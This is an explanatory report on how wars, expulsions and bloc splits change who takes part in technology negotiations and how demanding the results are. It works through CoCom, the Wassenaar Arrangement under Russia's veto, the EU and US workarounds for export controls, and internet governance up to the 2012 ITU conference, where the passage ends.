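# How geopolitical ruptures change the membership and ambition of technology negotiations

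## Ruptures, decision rules and the trade-off between breadth and depth

Governments negotiate over technology in dozens of separate bodies. Some of these bodies keep lists of chips and machine tools that companies may export only with a licence. Others draft treaties on cybercrime or debate autonomous weapons, and since 2023 a series of summits has dealt with the safety of artificial intelligence. Many of the participating states are rivals in other areas. When the rivalry turns into a war, an expulsion or a split into blocs, the talks seldom stop, but some states leave or lose their seats, the text that survives is often weaker, and part of the group may write a stronger one without the rest.

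Political scientists have argued since at least 1980 about how the membership of an agreement affects what it requires. They mostly studied fisheries, pollution, tariffs and missiles, so their conclusions should be applied to other subjects with care. This section begins with their debate because a rupture forces the remaining parties to choose whether to keep negotiating with all the states that matter or only with friendly ones.

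### Rupture, membership and ambition

A *rupture* is a war, expulsion, walkout or bloc split that breaks working relations between states that negotiate with each other. Unlike ordinary disagreement, which can last for decades, a rupture has a date, so observers can compare attendance lists, formal objections and drafts from before and after it. The comparison can still mislead, because a state that vetoed proposals both before and after a war may have had the same reasons throughout.

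*Membership* covers who may take part in a negotiation, who does, and who accepts the result. A charter or invitation list sets out who may take part, and meeting records show who came and spoke. Acceptance takes longer, because signing a treaty shows only an intention to join. A state is bound once it has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's consent, and the treaty is in force. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, notes that the large majority of agreements behind international institutions require ratification, and cites the United States' failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues observe that some agreements are signed but never enter into force.

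Membership is also the raw material of *breadth*, the share of states, or of the regulated activity, that an agreement covers. Counting states and counting activity can give very different answers. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members. Yet they accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, as Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

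*Ambition*, or depth, is how far an agreement makes states do what they would not have done without it. This definition comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Nobody can observe what states would have done without the agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either the state of affairs at signature or a projection of the earlier trend. Some famous treaties look less ambitious by this measure. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced launchers and bombers but allowed 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons, in line with what both sides had already planned. START, a decade later, cut warheads by 40 percent, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to call it deep because the baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that had ceased to exist.

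Ruptures cause the same problem with baselines. If allies would each have cut off exports to an invader on their own, their joint agreement to do so adds less than its text suggests. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, also makes a useful distinction between de jure depth, which researchers measure from written commitments, and de facto depth, which they measure from what members do.

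### How a rupture reaches the table

Formal expulsion is the most visible way a rupture changes membership, but it requires a rule that permits it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, had such a rule and used it to expel Russia in March 2022. Most bodies that work by consensus cannot remove a member against its will, because that member can block the decision. A state that has invaded its neighbour can therefore keep its seat, its access to drafts and its veto.

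After a rupture, other states may refuse to meet with the state they want to isolate. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven members of the G8 met without Russia and became the G7 again. This is easy in a group without a charter, but in a body with a statute, states that stay away risk leaving the drafting to the state they meant to isolate.

Where a single objection can stop a text, an isolated state can stay in the negotiations and block it, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the technology under discussion. It may want recognition or relief from sanctions, or it may want to show that nothing can happen without it.

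When a body is stuck, dissatisfied members can turn to another one. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) describes two ways of doing this. In regime shifting, more often called forum shifting, a coalition moves an issue to an existing body whose mandate or voting rules suit it better. In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new body, sometimes with membership restricted to like-minded states. Either counts as contested multilateralism only if the challenging body's rules conflict with those of the established body or significantly modify them, so working on the same subject is not enough.

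Their clearest example of a change of forum concerns patents. US companies wanted stronger protection in developing countries and took the demand to the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every state has one vote and developing countries were pushing to lower the standards that applied to them. The rich countries then moved the subject into the world trade talks. Developing countries' aims had not changed, but refusing would now have meant losing the tariff cuts in the same package. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, set minimum standards for every member of the new World Trade Organization (WTO), enforced through the WTO's dispute procedure. So a change of forum can produce an agreement that is both broad and demanding, provided the countries that move the talks control something the others want.

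In Morse and Keohane's account, a dissatisfied coalition with no outside option is stuck with the existing body, and one that can credibly threaten to use an outside option normally gets a concession. Open contest comes when the established members do not believe the threat or when a state with a veto refuses to adjust. Morse and Keohane describe this pattern but do not claim to explain when it occurs. Their account suggests that a negotiated concession becomes much less likely after a rupture, because the state whose consent a reform needs is often the one the reformers are in conflict with.

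### What the decision rule does

Under a *consensus rule*, a text passes only if no participant formally objects. Unanimity is slightly stricter because every participant must actively agree, but under either rule one state can block the text. These rules are even more common in practice than on paper. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reproduces counts from a database of international environmental regimes, in which consensus or unanimity made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules and 79 percent of the rules that states actually used. Qualified majority voting, which requires more than half the votes, fell from 22 percent on paper to 8 percent in use. States that are allowed to outvote each other mostly choose not to, probably in part because outvoting a state achieves little if, as Gilligan notes, it can refuse to sign the result.

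Arild Underdal drew a pessimistic conclusion in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" holds that collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law applies only when all significant parties must agree and they consider the measure solely on its own merits. In 1998 he narrowed it further, arguing that only pivotal parties, those without which the arrangement cannot work, have a veto in practice. The United States turned out not to be pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force without it.

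Underdal assumes that parties judge measures on their merits, so the reluctant party blocks only what it dislikes. A rupture makes this assumption less secure. A state in open conflict with the others may block a measure it could easily accept, and the outcome then falls below even the least ambitious program.

Hovi and Sprinz object that the law assumes every state goes its own way if there is no agreement. In an established body, the existing rule usually stays in force instead, so a veto can protect strict rules as well as lax ones. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions. Once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could veto lifting them. Russia is in a similar position in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral export-control group, where it has blocked many new entries on the control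 lists but cannot remove existing ones on its own.

The people who write the procedure can also reverse what happens when members fail to agree. The Security Council committee that lists people for sanctions over links to al-Qaida used to need consensus to remove a name. European courts twice struck down the EU regulations that implemented the listings, and Morse and Keohane report that the Council changed the procedure in 2011. If an ombudsperson recommends removal, the committee now needs consensus to overrule the recommendation, so a single member can no longer keep the person on the list by objecting.

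The order in which proposals are considered can also affect the outcome when each state has a veto. Suppose two states both prefer either of two reforms to the present situation, but one favours the strict reform and the other the mild one. If the strict reform comes up first, the less ambitious state vetoes it, knowing that its partner will then settle for the mild one. If the mild reform comes up first, the more ambitious state can veto it for the same reason, and the strict one passes. This assumes that neither state can credibly threaten to reject both, which is a strong assumption after a rupture.

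Under majority voting, no single state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by simple majority, or by two thirds on particularly important matters, and can start a negotiation that a large minority opposes, as it did in 2019 with the cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. How voting affects ambition depends on which states have the votes. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree on catalytic converters for small cars while unanimity was required, then adopted an ambitious standard once they could decide by majority. Other factors helped, according to Hovi and Sprinz, but few political cases come closer to showing the same states deciding the same question under two rules. Those states had also committed in advance to obey the majority, a commitment that few bodies dealing with technology can count on.

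Another option is open signature, in which willing states finish a text and then invite others to join. Outsiders cannot block the treaty, but it does not bind them either. The drafters must also decide how many ratifications will bring it into force. A high number protects the first members from having to act alone, but it gives hesitant states back some of their power to block.

### Does a smaller group agree on more?

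If the least willing participant sets an agreement's level of ambition, excluding that participant should raise it. Downs and colleagues reached this idea through work on enforcement. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in districts that have cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras had switched to easier pieces, just as states choose treaties they expect to keep.

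Downs and colleagues (1996) give the example of two states whose tariffs stand at 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer retaliation, and the deepest cut that even permanent retaliation can sustain is about 37 percent. Governments dislike punishing each other, partly because each expects to need some leniency later. One solution is to admit only states that will seldom be tempted to cheat. The smaller group may make up for its lost members with a stricter standard and firmer enforcement. Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states really face this choice.

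Two years later, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, by the same three authors, argued for starting with a small group. Gilligan gives a simplified version of their model, in which eleven states are ranked from most to least willing and the members choose one standard by majority vote. If all eleven join, they adopt the standard the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the one the third state prefers, which is a good deal stricter. The group can admit other states later, as they become more willing.

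Gilligan thinks the trade-off comes from holding all members to one standard. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state does not need the others to relax theirs before it joins, and a heavy polluter has no reason to want its neighbours to pollute more. He works this out for five states that bargain over pollution. Without an agreement, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. An agreement among all five lowers the total to about 2.2, with the fifth state making the smallest proportional cut, to 1.34. If the four could commit to excluding it, the total would be about 3.5. The four together emit 0.84 with the fifth state inside the agreement and 1.47 with it outside, because its cut is worth so much to them that they are willing to cut more in return.

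Gilligan's model requires unanimity among the invited states, so a refusal means no treaty for the time being. He acknowledges this, noting that his fifth state would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' efforts. He also grants that the trade-off returns wherever members must share a single policy, such as the euro or the European common external tariff. In this respect, a common list of forbidden exports looks more like a currency, while reporting duties that grow with the size of a country's industry look more like his pollution quotas.

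Gilligan lists the Montreal Protocol among the broad agreements whose founders never worried about depth. Downs and colleagues consider it shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. If they are right, Montreal shows only that an agreement can easily attract many members when it requires little of them, and Gilligan's argument depends more heavily on the model.

Later work has mostly complicated the idea of a trade-off between breadth and depth. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the dilemma too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect a trade-off when a large and varied group negotiates its first trade agreement, but expect it to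 vanish in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* gives some support for starting small, with a theoretical model in which a small coalition can grow large over time. The model contrasts narrow, deep and long-lived agreements with broad, shallow and short-lived ones.

### Five states and one rule

An invented example shows how much an agreement's effect depends on which states stay outside it. Five states prefer rules of strictness 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8. An agreement is as strict as its least willing member will accept, and its score is its strictness multiplied by the share of the regulated activity that its members hold. In the first case, each state holds 20 percent of the activity. In the second, the two least willing states hold 40 percent each and the other three split the remaining 20 percent equally.

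| Members | Strictness | Coverage, equal shares | Score | Coverage, two large reluctant states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Strictest four | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Strictest three | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Strictest two | 8 | 40% | 3.2 | 13% | 1.1 |

Leaving a state out makes an agreement more effective when strictness rises by a larger factor than coverage falls. If all states have equal shares, the best group leaves out two states and keeps the three that favour the strictest rules. If two reluctant states have large shares, the best group leaves out only one state, because a group of four still includes one of the large states. The three like-minded states alone would then achieve less than a weak agreement among all the states.

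The example leaves out factors that can reverse the ranking, such as activity moving to outsiders. The three-member group with equal shares scores 3.6. If its strict rule drives a quarter of the members' activity to the two states outside, the score drops to 2.7. Once more than about 44 percent has moved, the group scores below the universal agreement's 2.0.

Side payments favour breadth. If the others can pay the least willing state to accept strictness 4, all five join at that level and the score is 4.0, higher than any in the table. Hovi and Sprinz describe a similar case in the European talks on large combustion plants in the 1980s. Other governments compensated the states resisting alongside Britain until Britain was the only one left, and Britain then gave way. Such a payment is much harder to defend at home if the recipient is on the other side of a war.

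The example also holds every state to the same rule, an assumption Gilligan challenges. If each state joins at the strictness it prefers, the score for all five is 5.6 with equal shares and about 3.9 with the two large reluctant states. Both scores are higher than any in the table, although in the second case the side payment does slightly better, at 4.0. Both also require all five states to join. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* points out that offering all states the same agreement wastes incentives, because their compliance costs differ, while tailored agreements multiply the amount of negotiating. After a rupture, that includes negotiating with the state nobody wants to meet.

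## Export controls: CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Russian veto

An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before it sells certain goods abroad. Most arguments are about *dual-use* goods, such as machine tools, sensors and computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. One country's control achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, so a government that wants to keep technology from a rival has to persuade the other suppliers to refuse as well.

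Western governments have negotiated export controls since the late 1940s, first in CoCom, a small group of allies that tried to deny technology to the Soviet bloc, and then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has included Russia from the start. Wassenaar takes decisions by consensus, so Russia can block them. This became a serious problem for most other members when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

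### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, took shape in November 1949 and began work on 1 January 1950. It grew from seven members to 15 by 1953, and to 17 after Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. The members signed no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that they had ever written their understanding down. Secrecy suited several European governments, which might have had to withdraw if their voters or courts had looked closely at the arrangement.

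American aid helped hold CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to communist states. It never did so, and the Office could not tell whether this was because the allies had complied or because US officials wanted to avoid a quarrel. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the threat was losing its force.

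CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods, and the industrial list caused most of the argument. A company needed an exception to sell an item on that list to a communist country. Representatives met every week in Paris to consider requests, which required unanimous approval. The strictest member therefore decided on goods already listed, because one refusal kept the ban in place. Any member could also veto an addition to the list, so the least strict member decided on goods not yet listed. In both cases the veto protected the existing rule, as Hovi and Sprinz would expect.

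The Korean War made the group much stricter. Cupitt and McIntyre estimated from national lists and private interviews that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. The count is a rough measure, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them. The members also set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom. Its *China Committee Draft Reorganized China Special List* contained goods embargoed to China and North Korea in addition to those already restricted for the whole bloc. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the China embargo as a punishment for the war, whereas the controls on the Soviet Union were part of a long competition with another superpower.

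Once the fighting stopped, the allies wanted to trade again. The list was down to 170 items by August 1954, and in 1957 the members dropped the extra restrictions on China. Time's *Cutting the List* reported that in 1958, after five months of argument, they cut the list from 181 items to 118. The United States kept its own ban on trade with communist Asia, so other members' firms could sell goods there that American firms could not. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

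The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 reversed this trend. The United States announced that it would approve no more exceptions for the Soviet Union. Exceptions needed unanimity, so it could impose this "no exceptions" policy on the whole committee by itself. The policy also hurt American exporters, who had accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978, mainly because US firms led the world in computers. It lasted until 1989. Western European governments went along with it reluctantly, while several of them continued to negotiate a very large gas deal with Moscow.

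A pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe divided the CoCom allies in 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned US companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. CoCom had not agreed to this embargo. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed the companies that had signed contracts, and France ordered the French subsidiary of a US firm to deliver its compressors. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The European governments agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat, but they did not think this justified giving up the gas, and CoCom had no procedure for settling such a dispute.

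In 1987 US intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before, which made them harder for NATO to track. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes the investigation that followed, which found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so in 1988 Congress barred the two subsidiaries responsible from selling to the United States for three years. Lind and Mastanduno see this as part of a pattern in which Washington grew frustrated with its partners' enforcement and turned its controls on the partners themselves, causing crises in its alliances.

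Analysts still disagree about how much CoCom achieved. ChinaTalk concludes that it worked, but Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They cite Philip Hanson, a scholar of Soviet trade, who thought that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. They also cite Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort and was therefore judging his own programme. He estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped to give the United States a lead of two to five years. Shortly afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of the American lead to the Soviet economy, which could not make good use even of the technology it obtained.

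### From a shared embargo to a shared list

By 1990 the members disagreed about how much of CoCom to keep. A delegation from the US National Academies found almost nobody in Western Europe who wanted to abolish export controls. But most of the people it met no longer believed that the Warsaw Pact might invade, and many wanted a shorter list of controlled items. Germany in particular saw the East as a market.

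The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes what happened next. In 1992 CoCom opened a forum for former adversaries, and 42 countries took part. In April 1993 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. The 17 members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994, before they had a successor, and agreed to keep their national controls in the meantime. Negotiators agreed on the new body in December 1995, and it adopted its founding document in July 1996.

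The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after the Dutch town where the founding talks took place. It had 33 founding states (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*), including Russia, and now has 42 members. The last to join was India, which the members agreed to admit in December 2017. A candidate has to make or export arms or related goods, run effective export controls and keep to international non-proliferation norms, whatever its political system. The Arrangement names no target, but according to Lind and Mastanduno, most members privately had countries such as North Korea and Iran in mind.

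| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17, all of them US allies | 42, including Russia, Ukraine, India, Turkey and South Africa |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | None named |
| Adding an item to the list | Any member could block it | Any member can block it |
| Selling a listed item | Any member could block a sale to a target country | Each government decides for itself |
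| What members tell each other | Details of proposed sales, in advance | Transfers and refused licences, mostly afterwards |
| Legal force | None | None |

The important change was that members lost their veto over each other's exports. Under CoCom, the United States could stop a French computer sale to Moscow. Under Wassenaar, France can license a sale that the United States has refused. If the goods are sensitive, the refusal was recent and the sale is essentially the same, France only has to notify the other members within 60 days. Members can also choose not to apply additions to the control list that they have approved. In 2013 they agreed to control certain surveillance and hacking tools, but by 2016 the US government had decided to try to renegotiate the entry before applying it.

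Wassenaar's members revise the shared list by consensus, so any of them can block a change. NTI says that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no veto over list revisions, but this is true only of national controls, because no member can stop another from controlling an item at home. This arrangement did little harm while members had no common enemy and were not hostile to one another. The founders had nearly doubled the membership, from 17 to 33, by giving up the veto over one another's exports that made CoCom demanding, and they had given Russia, a former target of CoCom, a say in the list.

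### One objection

A new entry starts as a proposal from a member state. Technical specialists in the Experts Group discuss the parameters, such as the speed or precision above which a machine needs a licence. The annual plenary in Vienna then adopts the entry, and each government writes it into its own law. If one state objects, the proposal fails, and its sponsor can try again the following year. This process was slow even without a war. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, puts the time needed to add a technology at up to three years.

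Since 2022 Russia has used this power repeatedly. In a memorandum accompanying its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission explained that the export-control regimes had made few changes to their lists in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute's 2026 yearbook, likewise blames a Russian veto for the failure of several proposed additions. Wassenaar's public statements do not record failed proposals, so outsiders depend on accounts from frustrated governments. According to CSIS, Moscow wants to keep the Arrangement from turning against it and to veto anything that could harm its economic or security interests. If so, Russia might well have blocked some of the same items without a war, though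 it now has more reason to, since many of the proposed controls would apply to exports to Russia.

The other 41 members cannot outvote Russia because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus. They cannot expel it either, because the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and, as CSIS points out, adopting one would require unanimous agreement, including Russia's. Trying to expel Russia might also drive out states that dislike the precedent, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" arrangement. It would also be difficult for the others to leave and form a new arrangement, since many countries' export laws refer to the Wassenaar lists.

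The same rule lets one state block new members. Montenegro applied about ten years ago, and its government believes it has met all the conditions. The government says Russia has been obstructing the admission of new members for some time, according to *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a Radio Free Europe report published by The Geopost. The Russian embassy did not answer the reporters' questions. Montenegro joined NATO in 2017, and its relations with Moscow have been poor for more than a decade. The European Commission says one participating state, which it does not name, has also blocked Albania. Montenegro already applies the Wassenaar lists, so its exclusion does little to weaken the controls, but it complicates the country's bid to join the European Union, which expects candidates to join the arrangement.

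Russia has not blocked everything. At the first plenary after the invasion, in late 2022, members agreed new controls on technology for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion, according to NTI. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 revised or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance, and updated their guidelines on how companies should check their own exports. They reviewed pending membership applications but announced no admissions. The statement mentions no new entries for quantum computers or advanced chipmaking tools, the subjects Western members cared about most. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December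 2026, under a South Korean chair and in time for the thirtieth anniversary, but the Arrangement had published no outcome by 5 December.

### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Russia's opponents had already shown in 2022 that they could act together without Wassenaar. Within days of the invasion, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others imposed very similar restrictions on exports to Russia and Belarus. American rules also covered many goods made abroad with American technology, but Washington exempted countries that adopted comparable controls. The group, later called the Global Export Control Coalition, grew to 39 economies. It includes Taiwan, which is not in Wassenaar, but several Wassenaar members do not belong to it, including India, Turkey, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina.

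That coalition targeted only two countries. For new technologies, officials began to talk about "Wassenaar minus one", which could mean expelling Russia, founding a new regime or carrying on as if Russia were not there. US and EU officials discussed it in January 2024, and in practice they took the last course. CSIS counted a dozen updates to control rules by Western governments and the EU between February and October 2024, most of them on quantum computing, semiconductors or both. France went first, and Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain followed over the next six months. In September the United States, the Netherlands and Japan published new rules within three days of each other.

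The American rule of 6 September 2024 connected these national measures. It required licences for 24 technologies but waived the requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at first, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, though not every country qualified for every technology. A country therefore joins by changing its own law, and no other participant can veto its admission. The Commerce Department alone decides whether a country's controls are good enough, so the partners have no formal say over who belongs or what the list contains. CSIS warns that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may fall back on unilateral rules that apply in other countries, as it did in 1982.

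The EU faced a legal problem that individual states did not. Its common dual-use list applies in all 27 member states, and the Commission may change it only in line with commitments that those states have accepted as members of the international regimes. An item that Russia has vetoed is not a Wassenaar decision. In a policy paper of January 2024 the Commission proposed a way round this, described in Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*: it would add items that a regime had failed to adopt because a few participants blocked them. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments", also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control additional items. The Commission treated these as the commitments that the law requires. (Cyprus is not in Wassenaar, so the word "all" was a little generous.)

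The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November after neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within two months. It covers quantum computers and their cryogenic components, chipmaking and testing equipment, and some advanced computing chips. Britain introduced similar entries a month later, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

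The Commission then made the workaround routine. In 2026 it used the same route to add more kinds of computing chip and more chipmaking equipment to the list, including tools for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns in extreme ultraviolet lithography (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The additions took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the customs software firm AEB. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission sought to extend its power to amend the list for another five years. It described the extra Wassenaar commitments as an ordinary reason for using that power, alongside the regimes' own decisions.

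### Small groups for chips

Some technologies have so few suppliers that a few governments can control their export. Most of the equipment for making advanced chips comes from firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own firms' sales of such equipment to China, then pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to do the same. They agreed in early 2023 without publishing a text. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch controls took effect in September.

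A small group should do best in this situation, because the three governments hold nearly all of the regulated activity between them. In the invented example of five states, the three strictest did badly when the reluctant states held most of it. The three governments were not equally willing, however. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* says that The Hague restricted ASML under American pressure, and presents the common EU list partly as a way to spare single member states from facing such pressure alone. Lind and Mastanduno think that American and partner interests overlap only narrowly, because competition with China matters more to the security of the United States than to that of its partners, while trade with China matters more to the economies of Europe and East Asia. They expect controls to spread beyond the original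 few technologies, as CoCom's did, and partners to resent it.

A second grouping is wider and requires less of its members. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to join, though Israel and Singapore are outside Wassenaar. IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that the partners discussed cooperation on AI and chip supply chains at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Pax Silica mainly aims to secure supplies for its members. It has no common list of goods that they must refuse to sell to others, so it does not replace an export-control regime.

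### Speed, unevenness and the missing members

The EU turned the commitments of May 2025 into law for 27 countries in less than six months, whereas adding an item to the Wassenaar control lists can take up to three years. The controls also cover items that Wassenaar members could not agree to add. It is harder to say how much difference the joint effort made, because some of these governments would have acted alone anyway, and several already had.

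The early national lists were uneven. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names seven EU states with national lists, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Valdis Dombrovskis, then vice-president of the Commission, explained that goods controlled in one member state can move freely to another that does not control them properly, and leave the EU from there. Firms, especially small ones, also complained about having to follow several sets of rules. The common list of 2025 solved much of this problem, but national lists remain. The Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), other member states may use it to impose their own licence requirements on the same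 items.

The effect of having some members outside the group depends on the technology. For lithography machines, which almost nobody outside the group makes, it matters very little that India and Turkey have not adopted the new controls. It matters more for goods with many producers, and for finished chips, which a buyer in one country can resell to another. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight.

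Wassenaar's list had a reach beyond its members that a list drawn up by a few allies may lack. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow it without being members, and the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A government that wants to avoid taking sides can present a Wassenaar entry as an international standard because Russia and India accepted it too. Doing so with an American rule is harder, and European governments have been wary of any new regime that openly targets China.

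The United States has tried to close the gap by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The Bureau's stated reason is a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. The rule covers Singapore even though it is a partner in Pax Silica.

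Like-minded groups can also become divided. SIPRI reports that Western states' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because American policy had changed. Wassenaar has been deadlocked over the most important technologies since 2022, but neither Russia nor a new administration in Washington can remove an existing entry from its control lists on its own. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the older arms and export-control bodies, and took this as a sign that many states still value them.

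## Internet governance: the 2012 treaty split and the forums after 2022

Russia can block changes to the Wassenaar control lists, but no government has a veto in the bodies that keep the internet running. Russia, China and many developing countries have objected to this for more than twenty years and want states to set the rules, preferably in the United Nations. The United States, Europe and most of the internet industry defend the existing bodies, in which governments sit beside companies, engineers and campaigners. The dispute split a telecommunications treaty in 2012, and ten years later Russia's invasion of Ukraine put pressure on both the UN bodies and the ones governments share with others.

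### Two ways to run a network

For the internet to work, networks must follow the same technical standards, no two networks can hold the same numerical addresses, and a domain name must lead to the same place from any country. Engineers write many of the standards in open groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, coordinates names and addresses. It manages the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .com or .ru. Governments have seats on an advisory committee, but ICANN's board can reject their advice.

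Supporters call this *multistakeholder* governance, because anyone with a stake in the network may take part. Critics say that few people from poor countries can afford to attend the meetings, and that the companies with the most staff and expertise come from a few rich countries.

In the rival model, states decide, usually through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). This UN agency was founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraph lines and now manages radio frequencies and satellite positions. Each of its 194 member states has one vote. Companies and universities can take part but cannot vote.

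The two camps met at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars at Georgia Tech, describes the summit as a hostile reaction by governments to an internet that had begun to govern itself in the late 1990s. At Tunis, governments defined internet governance as a joint task of states, business and civil society "in their respective roles", and reserved international public policy for states. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments but did not settle what that meant. Scholars at the Project think the division of roles could never work, because nobody can separate public policy for the domain name system from its daily management.

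The Tunis summit also produced the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting that is open to everyone and has no power to make decisions. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* records that the IGF had a temporary mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015.

### Dubai, December 2012

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 ITU treaty. The treaty dealt mainly with how national telephone companies connected international calls and shared the income. By 2012 most of these companies were private and negotiated their own terms, and calls were moving onto the internet. Many African and Arab governments wanted to recover the lost revenue and have a say over the networks it had moved to. Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, had promised that the conference would work by consensus.

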